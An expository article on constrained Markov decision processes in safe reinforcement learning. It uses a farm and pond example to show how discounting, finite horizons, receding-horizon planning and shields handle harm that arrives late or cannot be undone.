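# Discounting, time horizons and irreversibility in constraints that protect the future

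## Constraints on an agent's decisions, and harm that comes late

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is anything that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a trading program, or a fishing company setting its catch each year. Designers and regulators often pair the goal with a limit, such as a ceiling on expected harm or a rule never to leave a region they have declared safe. The examples usually involve immediate harm, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a robot dropping a glass. But harm can also arrive decades after the act that caused it, build up from steps that are each too small to matter, or consist of the permanent loss of a possibility. Whether a limit guards against such harm depends largely on how the person who set it chose to account for time. Environmental economists and moral philosophers work on the same problem under other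 names.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

Suppose a farmer grows vegetables beside a pond. Each spring the farmer checks the soil and water (the state) and decides how much fertiliser to spread (the action). The harvest brings in money (the reward), but some of the fertiliser washes into the pond and kills fish (the cost). Next year's state depends on this year's state and action, and partly on luck, because rainfall varies. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "two sacks if the pond is clear, one if it is green". It may also assign probabilities to actions, as when the farmer tosses a coin to choose between one sack and two.

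A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the mathematical version of the farm. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving between any two states under each action, and a reward for every step. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. If phosphorus has been collecting in the pond's mud for thirty years, the state must include the amount there, or the model cannot represent its eventual effects.

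A constrained MDP adds one or more costs, kept apart from the reward, and a limit on each. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Policies that meet the limit d are feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest reward. Recent work, such as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), still starts from this formulation. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a typical use, choosing measures that protect the environment while maintaining economic output. "Expected" here means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a hundred fish counts the same as killing one for certain.

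### A limit and a penalty

A seemingly simpler way to handle the farmer's problem is to replace the limit with a penalty, a fixed amount subtracted from the reward for each dead fish. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. If the penalty is 10 per fish, an extra sack that kills one fish and earns 11 is worth spreading, and so is the next sack that does the same. A limit of five fish rules out killing a sixth, however much the vegetables would earn. The limit is laxer in one respect, because it gives the agent no reason to spare the first five fish, whereas the penalty applies to every one.

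Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in training neural networks. Part of their case is about accountability. A limit states a level, so anyone can check whether the system meets it, and raising that level is a visible change. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Under a penalty, a language model that is supposed to give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness, without anyone having recorded that trade. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences.

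The rest of their case is a mathematical example. A single variable x lies between 0 and π/2, and the aim is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. If the limit is replaced with a penalty of c sin x, added to cos x, no value of c gives that answer. When c is below 1, the best choice is x = π/2, which violates the limit as much as possible. When c is above 1, it is x = 0, which over-complies and gives the worst possible performance. When c is exactly 1, the two extremes tie.

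Ramirez and colleagues' example depends on how its functions curve. They show that for convex problems (roughly, those where a blend of two solutions is never worse than the blend of their scores), the right penalty weight makes the constrained solution one of the best choices. Even then, the weight may not single out that solution, as a two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. In the right state, it can only stay, earning +1 on both. The expected second reward must not fall below zero, and only the first step counts.

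Suppose the agent starts on the left three times out of four. Always moving gives an expected second reward of −0.5 and breaks the constraint. Never moving satisfies it but earns only 0.25 on the main reward. The best feasible policy moves one time in three and earns 0.5. If the second reward is instead added to the first with a weight λ, moving from the left is worth 1 − λ, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 it is indifferent among all policies, including those that break the constraint.

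These results bear on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues examine in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that were true without conditions, a designer could replace limits with a well-chosen reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that a class of goals that includes constrained MDPs does not in general reduce to a reward that stays fixed over time. In practice, many algorithms enforce a limit with a penalty that rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

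Moral philosophy has a close relative of the limit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) the American philosopher Robert Nozick treated individual rights as side-constraints, which rule out certain acts even when the acts would bring about more good overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives unprovoked killing as the model case. Someone who accepts the constraint does not set the killing against its benefits and find it too costly; the act is out before any weighing starts. Nor is a right a goal to achieve as often as possible. In the example that Pomona College uses to explain Nozick, an innocent person's rights restrict what a sheriff may do, whatever a calculation of the effects would show. A constrained MDP shares the refusal to trade harm against reward, but a limit above zero lets some harm through. It also applies to a policy's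 expected total and not to single acts, so that low harm in one run of events can offset high harm in another. (Who is owed side-constraints, and whether people not yet born are, is a further question.)

One set of instructions can combine absolute limits with weighing. Anthropic tells its Claude language models to weigh most possible harms against benefits, and counts irreversibility as one factor that makes a harm more severe. It also forbids a few acts, such as helping to create bioweapons, whatever instructions the models are given.

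### Adding up costs over time

So far C(π) has stood for "expected total cost", and the phrase does not yet mean anything definite. Costs arrive in a sequence, c₀ at step 0, c₁ at step 1 and so on, and someone has to say how to turn the sequence into something that a limit can apply to. The plain sum will not always do. If the farm runs for ever and kills one fish a year, the sum is infinite and exceeds every limit, however generous. There are four common answers:

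- A discounted sum multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and adds up over all time: the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … must not exceed d.
- A finite sum adds costs at full weight up to a fixed last step n and leaves out everything after it: the expected value of c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ must not exceed d.
- A long-run average divides the expected sum of the first n costs by n and takes the value that this ratio approaches as n grows without bound.
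- A per-step condition does no adding, and requires the cost at every single step to stay at or below some level w.

The same limit has very different effects on a discounted total, a finite sum and a long-run average. With γ = 0.99, a policy that has a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Its sum over the first 1,000 steps is 1,000, and its long-run average is 1. A limit of 500 therefore forbids this policy on the finite sum but allows it on the other two measures. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many benchmark tasks set their limit as an undiscounted sum over an episode, although the problem is usually stated with discounted costs, and that the limit has to be on the same scale as the sum it constrains.

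The discounted sum is the most familiar of the four, for reasons that have little to do with harm. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say it is popular because it has the same form as the usual sum of rewards. If reward and cost share a discount factor, a weighted mix of the two is again an ordinary discounted reward, and existing algorithms apply. But they need not share one, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives cost its own discount factor. Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, note that the two can differ but use a single factor to keep the notation simple. That simplification is harmless in a paper on obstacle avoidance, but simpler notation would be an odd reason for deciding how much harm a century away counts.

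*ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, recommends discounted sums for long-term requirements, with the robot's energy use in mind. Discounting the far future matters little there because a walking robot's long term is short. A variant of the finite sum stops at an event instead of a date. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* adds costs until the system enters a specified set of states, so the choice of that set determines which costs count. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the per-step condition with a robot that holds a glass and may let go only over a stable surface. A single drop violates the condition, even after a thousand safe steps.

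Two more choices apply to each of these four. The first is whether the limit must hold in expectation or with certainty. Several of the seven constraint forms that Wachi and colleagues review require it to hold with probability 1, so a good outcome cannot offset a bad one. The second is the step from which costs are counted. The standard problem counts from step 0, so a policy can be acceptable on average and still lead to high costs after an unlucky turn. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this by limiting the discounted cost still to come after every history that the agent could reach.

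### Three test cases

Three small cases make it possible to compare constraints on harm that comes late. All of them can happen on the farm.

In the delayed-loss case, an act at step 0 brings an immediate reward and causes a loss of 1 at step D. Nothing happens in between, and no later action can prevent the loss. For example, the farmer buries a drum of pesticide that will leak into the pond after D years. The loss is the same size whether D is 10 or 10,000.

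In the rising stock example, which represents the phosphorus in the mud, each step of ordinary business adds 1 to a stock that never drains. The stock does no damage until it passes 1,000, after which every further step does 1 unit of damage. No single addition is to blame, since the 1,001st is no larger than the first. The designer also has to decide whether the cost function measures damage, which makes the first 1,000 steps count as zero, or additions, which means the agent is penalized from the start for something that has not yet hurt anyone.

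In the trap, an action leads to a state, or a set of states, that the agent can never leave. Once the pond turns to algae, no later restraint brings back clear water. The trap's measured cost depends on what the designer chose to count. A cost function that counts dead fish will read zero once there are no fish left to kill. Not every trap is bad. The right-hand state in the two-state example is a trap by this definition, and it gives a reward of +1 at every step forever.

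Much of the theory of learning agents assumes that there are no traps. Wachi and colleagues note that conventional algorithms assume an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, an assumption that fails when an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action.

Two questions apply to each kind of constraint: which of the delayed loss, the rising stock and the trap it forbids, and whether forbidding them preserves what is valuable in the future. A constraint can forbid them and still fail to preserve what is valuable. For example, a limit may stop the farmer from burying the drum because someone listed the pond among the costs, but still allow the farmer to plough up a meadow that nobody thought to list.

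## Discounted cost constraints

Under a discounted limit, one number decides whether the farmer may bury the drum of pesticide. The constraint is

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expected value. The drum's only cost is the loss of 1 at step D, so its discounted total is γᴰ. The farmer may bury it whenever γᴰ is no larger than d. The table gives γᴰ for three discount factors.

| Delay D | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
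|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 500 steps | 0.0066 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 steps | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.37 |

With γ = 0.99, one step per year and a limit of 0.1, a drum that will leak in 100 years counts as 0.37, so the limit forbids it. A drum that will leak in 230 years counts as 0.099, so the limit allows it, although the fish are just as certain to die. A 10% chance of killing them today counts as 0.1, so the constraint treats certain ruin in 230 years as slightly less serious than a 10% risk of ruin today. If the losses were 1,000 years away, the farmer could ruin about 2,300 ponds and still comply.

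Delaying a harm can therefore satisfy the limit just as shrinking it can. At this discount factor, every 69 years of delay halves the amount the harm counts towards the limit. A farmer with the 100-year drum can comply by taking out about three quarters of the pesticide (if the damage is proportional to the amount), or by buying a thicker drum that holds for another 130 years. An agent that maximises reward under the limit will pick whichever option gives it more reward.

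The limit also does little about the phosphorus in the mud if the cost function measures damage. Business as usual then has a cost of 0 for 1,000 steps and 1 at every step after that, which gives a discounted total of 0.0043. The same endless damage would total 100 if it started today. If the cost function counts additions to the stock instead, business as usual totals 100 from the outset and the limit rules it out. Now suppose that being in the trap has a cost of 1 at every step. The limit prevents the agent from entering now but allows it to enter at step 688, when the endless cost that follows, discounted back to step 0, totals just under 0.1.

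The usual summary of discounting is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. How long that lasts depends on the length of a step. For the farmer, it is a century. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot that acts 50 times a second, so 100 steps last two seconds.

A limit of exactly zero avoids the problem because, if costs are never negative, a discounted total of zero means that no cost occurs at any delay. *SB-TRPO* (2025) builds a training method on this fact, and notes that most earlier work sets limits above zero. But a zero limit rules out any act with the slightest chance of harm, which in an uncertain world may rule out every act. It also requires very precise estimates, and an agent that estimates costs from experience can hardly distinguish 0.00004 from 0.

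### What the discount factor stands for

The discount factor γ can express a preference for the present. With yearly steps and γ = 0.99, harm next year matters 1% less than the same harm this year. Whether anyone may hold that preference about harm to other people is a separate moral question. γ can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. The process is then still running at step t with probability γᵗ, and a cost due at step t is incurred only if it is. The expected undiscounted sum of costs until the process ends therefore equals the discounted sum over all time. At γ = 0.99 the process lasts 100 steps on average, which equals the effective horizon.

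*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses this random-ending reading and requires the time of the ending to be independent of what happens in the process. A satellite's fuel use roughly meets this condition. If debris has the same small chance of destroying the satellite every month, whatever the operators do, fuel use planned for later months may never happen, and discounting it weights it by the probability that the satellite survives until then.

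The drum fits badly because the farmer may sell up next year, but the drum and the pond will stay where they are. An ending justifies discounting the loss only if it removes the thing that would suffer the loss. γ = 0.99 would be right only if the pond had a 1% chance of vanishing for unrelated reasons every year for centuries. The farmer's choices would also have to leave that chance unchanged, which is an odd assumption in a model meant to stop the farmer from destroying the pond.

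Much of the research uses γ as a computational device, without claiming that it describes an ending. The humanoid's training episodes last ten seconds, and Mestres and colleagues used a factor below 1 because it worked better in their experiments. The theory in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) has no discounting, but the experiments use γ = 0.99 to match the methods they compare against. In cases like these, we can't infer from γ how long a pond, a patient or a city will last.

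### The case for discounting

The simplest use of discounting is to make infinite sums finite, so that policies whose costs never end can be compared. Discounting isn't needed for this in the drum example, because the undiscounted sum is 1.

Discounting to make a sum finite can also reverse the ranking of two policies. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example under the heading "The dangers of discounting". A robot starts at position 0 and wants to reach position 5, where it can stop and incur no further cost. Each step moves it one place left or right, and costs 1 at position 0, 2 at position 1 and so on up to 5 at position 4. Walking straight to the goal costs 15 in total. If the robot instead keeps pushing left against the end of the line, it stays at position 0 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step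 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying put costs 10 and walking to the goal costs about 11.4, so the optimal policy under discounting never reaches the goal and its undiscounted cost is infinite.

Georgiev and colleagues discount the quantity that the robot minimises, but their example also applies to limits. A discounted limit of 11 would allow the policy with infinite true cost and forbid the one that costs 15. In this example, a discount factor above about 0.92 corrects the problem. But they also show that whenever an agent can reach a goal but can also go round in a circle, some choice of costs and discount factor makes circling optimal. They accept that discounting may suit highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets. For robots, they prefer costs with a physical meaning, such as time or energy, added up until the task ends.

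Discounting also helps learning converge. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, the algorithm usually keeps an estimate, called a cost critic, of the future cost from each state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost critic as a discounted sum. To update it, the algorithm adds the cost of one step to γ times the estimate for the next state. This multiplies any error in the next state's estimate by γ, so each full round of updates reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.99, about 69 rounds are enough to halve the largest error, but at γ = 1 it is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

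Learning without discounting can still converge, under stricter conditions. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) gives two sufficient conditions. Either every policy eventually reaches a final state, or at least one does and the others have infinite cost. Georgiev and colleagues prove that in a fully predictable world, a simple undiscounted learning rule finds the exact values after finitely many updates if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The drum is an easy case for such a rule because, if the state includes the number of years until the leak, the updates carry the full loss of 1 back to the burial. This may be slow for a very long countdown, which is a reason to look for a faster method but doesn't change how bad the leak is.

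Another reason to discount costs is to reduce noise. Suppose each step's cost fluctuates independently with variance σ². The plain sum over 1,000 yearly steps has variance 1,000σ², while the discounted sum at γ = 0.99 has variance of about 50σ², so the agent needs far fewer trials to estimate it. But the discounted sum is a different quantity. If a leak with a cost of 1 is certain to happen in year 1,000, there is no variance to reduce, and discounting changes the estimate from the correct value of 1 to about 0.00004.

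The most serious argument for discounting is that models become unreliable far ahead. A small error in predicting one step feeds into the next, and after 500 steps the prediction may be worthless. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, face this problem because they learn sepsis treatments from hospital records and cannot experiment on patients. They note that researchers commonly use shorter planning periods and cautious discounting to limit the effect of model errors, and they call their own version of the argument heuristic.

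The argument is persuasive for rewards, since an agent that ignores doubtful distant gains will not sacrifice much for them. But uncertainty about distant costs is a reason for more caution. If the farmer cannot predict what the pesticide will do after 500 years, it may do less damage than the model predicts, or more, and a weight of 0.0066 treats the damage as almost zero. A cautious designer would add a margin for the uncertainty. The drum example involves no such uncertainty, because it specifies when the leak will happen and how much it will destroy.

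These are four good reasons to discount inside an algorithm, but they don't show that a harm with a known delay is small.

### From discounted cost to the chance of a violation

People who set safety limits usually care about a probability, such as the chance that a chemical tank ever overflows. Geibel and Wysotzki show how to write that chance as an expected cost. They treat every dangerous state as final and assign a single cost of 1 for entering one. The undiscounted sum of costs is then 1 in runs that reach a dangerous state and 0 in all others, so its average is the probability of reaching one.

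Multiplying those costs by γᵗ can only make the sum smaller, so the discounted risk is a lower bound on the true risk, whereas a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Keeping the discounted risk below 1% therefore does not guarantee that the true risk is below 1%. The gap widens the later the accidents happen, and at γ = 0.99 a certain disaster at step 1,000 has a discounted risk of 0.004%.

Mestres and colleagues measure how wide the gap can be over a fixed period. They want the agent to stay in the safe set from step 0 to step T with probability at least 1−δ. Their constraint gives the agent an allowance of δ/(T+1) per step, charges 1 for each unsafe step, and requires the discounted charges not to exceed the discounted allowances on average. Without discounting, any policy that meets this constraint has the safety they want. With discounting, they can guarantee only that the probability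 of a violation is at most δκ, where

κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᵀ)/(T+1).

The factor κ equals 1 when γ = 1 and grows as γ falls. For a fixed T, the extra risk δ(κ−1) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, roughly in proportion to 1−γ. To restore the original guarantee when γ is below 1, the designer divides the per-step allowance by κ.

The paper does not include a worked example, but one is easy to calculate. For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,314. If the designer asked for at most a 1% chance of violation, the formula guarantees only that the probability is at most 23, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Restoring the 1% limit requires cutting the allowance per step from about 0.00001 to about 0.0000000043. With γ = 0.9999, κ is only 1.05, and the guaranteed limit rises from 1% to 1.05%.

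The tightened constraint is much stricter about early violations than late ones. The smaller allowances sum to δγᵀ, the discounted weight of a 1% chance of violation at the last step. The same total applies to a violation at the first step, so the agent must keep the chance of that below about one in 2.3 million, although the designer would have accepted one in a hundred. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the tightening makes the constraint more conservative. It also gives no guarantee for step 1,001. For any γ below 1, κ grows without bound as the period gets longer, so no single discount factor gives a useful guarantee for every period.

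Yan and colleagues suggest that a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the tightening unnecessary. They want to keep the agent, with high probability up to some step H, among the conditions and treatments that their hospital records cover. Their discounted total leaves out part of every violation before H, but it includes violations after H, which do not matter for the target. They argue that near γ = 1 the surplus outweighs the shortfall, so a limit on the total is also a limit on the probability. This needs a surplus. A policy that violates the limit once, before H, and never again has none, and its discounted total stays below the true probability for every γ below 1. The drum is such a policy whenever D is less than H. (A similar limit holds for some functions that measure whether an agent can reach safety: in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the discounted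 value approaches the true one as the factor approaches 1.)

### Training on one total and reporting another

Researchers often train agents on discounted cost but judge them by a different measure. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* observed that many benchmark tasks set an undiscounted limit on a problem that the theory states with discounting. Mestres and colleagues train their robots on discounted cost and report the share of episodes with at least one violation. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* estimates costs with a discount factor of 0.99 and reports the agent's accumulated cost. *e-COP* (2024) compares methods by their totals over an episode, including on some Safety Gym tasks, although several of the rival methods come from the discounted setting.

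Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach to safe exploration. Terminology makes the mismatch easy to overlook. For example, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls a discounted sum over infinitely many steps an "episodic constraint" and describes it as a limit on the whole trajectory.

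Reporting the undiscounted figure is the better practice, since it can reveal harm that the training objective missed. But the designer still has to convert the undiscounted limit into a discounted one. Over an episode of 1,000 steps with the same cost at each, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is a tenth of the undiscounted total, so an undiscounted limit of 50 becomes a discounted limit of 5. This conversion fails if the costs come late. A cost of 1,000 at the final step has a discounted total of 0.04, well below the limit of 5.

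*SaFormer* (2023), a method that learns from recorded data, gives some evidence that the difference between discounted and undiscounted costs matters in practice. It was competitive with existing methods under discounted cost limits and still performed well under undiscounted ones, where every other method tested broke the limits. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and it does not show how much of the failure came from late costs.

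### Repairs

The smallest fix is to give cost its own discount factor, closer to 1 than the one for reward. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier method, Sauté RL, that does this. With a cost discount factor of 0.9999, the leak after 1,000 years has a discounted cost of 0.90, which exceeds a limit of 0.1. The same limit still allows a leak after about 23,000 years, so the fix only postpones the point at which harm that is certain to happen becomes acceptable.

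Unequal factors also make the problem harder to solve. With 0.99 for reward and 0.9999 for cost, the weight of cost relative to reward is about 21,000 times higher at step 1,000 than at step 0. The best policy may therefore have to change with time even when the state does not. Geibel and Wysotzki cite results by Feinberg and Shwartz showing that, with equal factors, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step and chooses actions at random in at most one state (for a single constraint and a fixed starting state). With unequal factors, the optimal policy may have to vary and randomise up to some step before it settles into a fixed rule. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that a learner restricted to fixed rules without randomisation may oscillate indefinitely. This may partly explain why papers such as *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*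 (2018) use one factor for both.

Geibel and Wysotzki suggest keeping two estimates of risk, one discounted and one undiscounted. Their algorithm scores each policy by its weighted reward minus its risk. The weight starts at zero, which gives the safest policy, and rises until the risk in some state exceeds the threshold. The agent can learn with the discounted risk, which converges reliably, while the algorithm uses the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop. They tested this on a grid of 36 squares where the agent slips in a wrong direction 21% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a risk threshold of 0.13. The version with two estimates found the same policy as the version that used only the undiscounted risk. This is a modest test, because accidents on so small a grid come early. If they had come late, they would barely have affected the discounted risk the agent learns from,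 and the undiscounted check could have rejected the agent's policies but not pointed to better ones.

Milosevic and colleagues make the discount factor depend on the state and the action. At each step, the agent has a probability α of continuing, which is 1 if there is no violation and falls as the violation gets worse. The agent's reward at that step is multiplied by α and the discount factor becomes γα, so a violation reduces both present and future reward. Under the constraint, the agent's probability of surviving until a random end time must be at least a set value. They tested the method on a simulated human body with 90 muscles, where violations included excessive joint torque. After 21 million simulation steps, it matched the most realistic walking the reference method achieved, which had taken that method 90 million steps.

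This makes the chance of an ending depend on what the agent does, as it should when the agent can cause the ending. But late harm is still discounted, because γ remains in the formula. If the leak ends everything at step D, the agent survives to the random ending with probability 1−γᴰ. A requirement of 90% survival allows the drum once the delay reaches 230 steps, as does the discounted limit of 0.1. Milosevic and colleagues do not offer the method as a general substitute for limits on total cost. They show that total cost can grow arbitrarily large while their survival measure stays the same.

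One fix for the drum case is to keep γ unchanged and apply the limit again after every reachable history, as *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* does. One year before the leak, the remaining discounted cost is 0.99, far above the limit of 0.1. Every policy that buries the drum reaches that point, so the constraint forbids burying it no matter how long the leak is delayed, provided that the model keeps track of the drum. The trap violates the constraint as soon as the agent enters it, and business as usual violates it as the stock approaches 1,000.

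If the limit is 0.1 everywhere, the rule also forbids a drum with a one-in-a-million chance of leaking, because it applies to every history with nonzero probability, including the one in which the drum has just begun to leak. The model allows a different limit for each state, so the designer can soften the rule by setting a higher limit for the leaking state. The rule then allows a drum that is unlikely to leak but still forbids one that is certain to, because that drum exceeds the limit the year before it leaks.

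Setting a separate limit for each starting state can require a policy with memory. Suppose that two starting states lead to the same third state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. The agent should take the action only if it started in the second state, so it has to remember where it began. A policy that depends only on the present state can never take the action without breaking the first limit, so it earns nothing. Finding even a roughly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method almost certainly does not exist. There is an efficient method for policies with memory, which can get as close to the best reward as the designer likes while exceeding each limit by no more than a chosen margin.

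## Finite horizons, per-step limits and running budgets

A designer who wants late harm to count in full can use the finite sum, which has no discounting and stops at a fixed last step n. With n = 1,000 and a limit of 0.1, the farmer may not bury a drum that leaks in year 230, 500 or 1,000, because each leak counts as 1. A drum that leaks in year 1,001 counts as 0. Discounting would reduce the weight of harm gradually with delay, but this sudden drop gives a farmer who can choose between drums a reason to pick one that holds until just after year 1,000.

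### Running down stocks before the end

A finite horizon also lets the agent use things up as the last step approaches. Suppose a tenant has the farm for 30 years, and the constraint counts a cost of 1 for every year that begins with no fish in the pond, with a limit of zero on the total. For 29 years the tenant has to leave enough fish to breed. In year 30 the tenant can sell all the fish, because the first year to begin with an empty pond is year 31, which the sum leaves out. The same goes for soil, groundwater and anything else the tenant could draw down faster than it recovers.

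The tenant treats the same pond differently in year 3 and in year 30, so the best policy depends on the time left as well as on the state. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is true of finite horizons in general, then omit time from their notation for brevity. Stopping the sum at the horizon does no harm in many robot experiments, because someone returns the robot to its starting position and nothing carries over, but the pond's condition does carry over.

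### Planning with a moving window

A planner can avoid having a last year by moving the end of the plan forward at every step. In model predictive control, also called receding-horizon control, a planner works out the best sequence of actions for the next H steps, carries out only the first, observes the new state and plans again. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) describes the choice of H as a trade-off, because a longer window gives better solutions but takes more computing time. Each of the tenant's plans may still end with emptying the pond, but the tenant always replans before reaching that step.

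Harm beyond the window still counts for nothing when the decision is made. With a window of 100 one-year steps, the farmer can bury a drum that will leak in year 150. The leak enters the window in year 50, when nobody can prevent it.

The rising stock is a harder test, because the farmer can act on a warning. Business as usual adds 1 per step and the damage begins when the stock passes 1,000, so a 100-step window first shows the crossing at about step 900. That is enough notice if the farmer can stop adding phosphorus at once. But if the inflow can fall by only 0.004 per step, perhaps because the whole farm has to switch crops, cutting it from 1 to 0 takes 250 steps. The inflow averages one half over that time, which adds about 125 to the stock. A farmer who starts cutting as fast as possible at step 900 therefore ends up with a stock of about 1,025, and the damage is permanent because the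 stock never drains.

A planner that maximises reward would probably start later still. At step 900, a very small cut is enough to keep the stock at or below 1,000 for the next 100 steps. At step 920, the planner can still meet that limit by cutting at the maximum rate, which brings the stock to just under 1,000 at step 1,020, with the inflow still at 0.6. One step later, no plan keeps the stock within the limit for the next 100 steps, and if the planner waits until then, the stock peaks at about 1,045. To stay within 1,000, the cuts had to begin by about step 875, when every 100-step forecast was still within the limit.

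### Making sure that a next plan exists

Recursive feasibility, the property that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will also exist after the next action, fails at step 921. The standard fix in control theory is to require each plan to end in a terminal set, a set of acceptable states in which the agent always has some action that keeps it in the set.

On the farm, an inflow of q takes 250q steps to stop and adds about 125q² to the stock in that time. The terminal set therefore contains every state in which the stock plus 125q² is at most 1,000. With this condition, a 100-step window is long enough. At step 875, the fastest possible cuts lead to a stock of 955 and an inflow of 0.6 at the end of the window, and 955 + 125 × 0.36 is exactly 1,000. The planner starts cutting then because it would have no acceptable plan if it waited any longer.

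The proof that this always works is short. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The agent has a plan of H actions that meets every limit and ends in the terminal set.
2. It carries out the first action and deletes it from the plan. If the model is exact, the agent is now in the state that the plan predicted.
3. The remaining H − 1 actions still meet every limit and still end in the terminal set.
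4. From there, some action keeps the state in the set. Adding it to the end gives a plan of H actions that meets every limit, so the agent has an acceptable plan at the next step too.

The planner may find a better plan, but it can always fall back on this leftover one. The terminal condition also rules out burying the drum, however long the leak is delayed. Once a drum that is certain to leak is in the ground, the pond can't stay clean forever, so no plan may end in that state.

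The argument needs an exact model and limits that don't change. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies it to the spread of disease, where forecast transmission rates must match the true rates throughout the window. In practice, health authorities would revise the forecast at every step, and a revision can leave them without an acceptable plan. The paper addresses this by planning against an upper bound on transmission. A farmer unsure how much phosphorus each sack releases could likewise plan for the largest plausible amount.

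The other difficulty is finding the terminal set. The farm's set took one line of algebra, but for most robots nobody knows how to compute it exactly. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual workarounds. A long enough window makes the terminal set unnecessary, but in general nobody knows how long it has to be, and planning that far ahead may take too much computing time. On the farm, 250 steps would be enough. Engineers can also use a small set known to be safe, such as the states in which the robot stands still, but then every plan has to end with the robot at rest, so it moves slowly. On the farm, this would mean requiring every plan to end with zero inflow. Since the inflow can fall by at most 0.4 in 100 steps, the farmer could never run it above 0.4.

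Many engineers instead train a neural network to approximate a larger set. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the guarantee then disappears unless every state in the approximate set has a safe move that stays inside it. Even an approximation that errs on the small side may contain states with no such move. Engineers also commonly let plans end outside the set, with a heavy penalty for doing so. This keeps the planner running when it would otherwise find no plan, but the system can then drift out of the set and later break the limits the set was meant to protect.

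Lunardi and colleagues propose using sets that the state may leave for a limited number of steps, provided that it can return, and applying the condition at other points of the plan as well as at its end. In simulations, a six-jointed robot arm broke the limits less often with their methods than with existing ones, and followed the desired path about as well. They suspect that such sets are easier to compute and certify, but they have not tested this thoroughly.

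### Shields that look a few steps ahead

A shield is a separate program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that might break a safety rule. It can protect an agent that has already learned its policy, but its designers also have to decide how far ahead it should look.

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, gave an early and clear measurement of what a short look-ahead can do. They wrote 43 safety rules for Atari 2600 video games, such as not losing a life or not overheating a gun, and tested agents trained with leading methods of the time. Every agent broke 24 of the 43 rules. The researchers then added a shield that used the game's emulator to simulate what could happen over the next few steps. The shield chose the action the agent ranked highest among those with at least one safe continuation.

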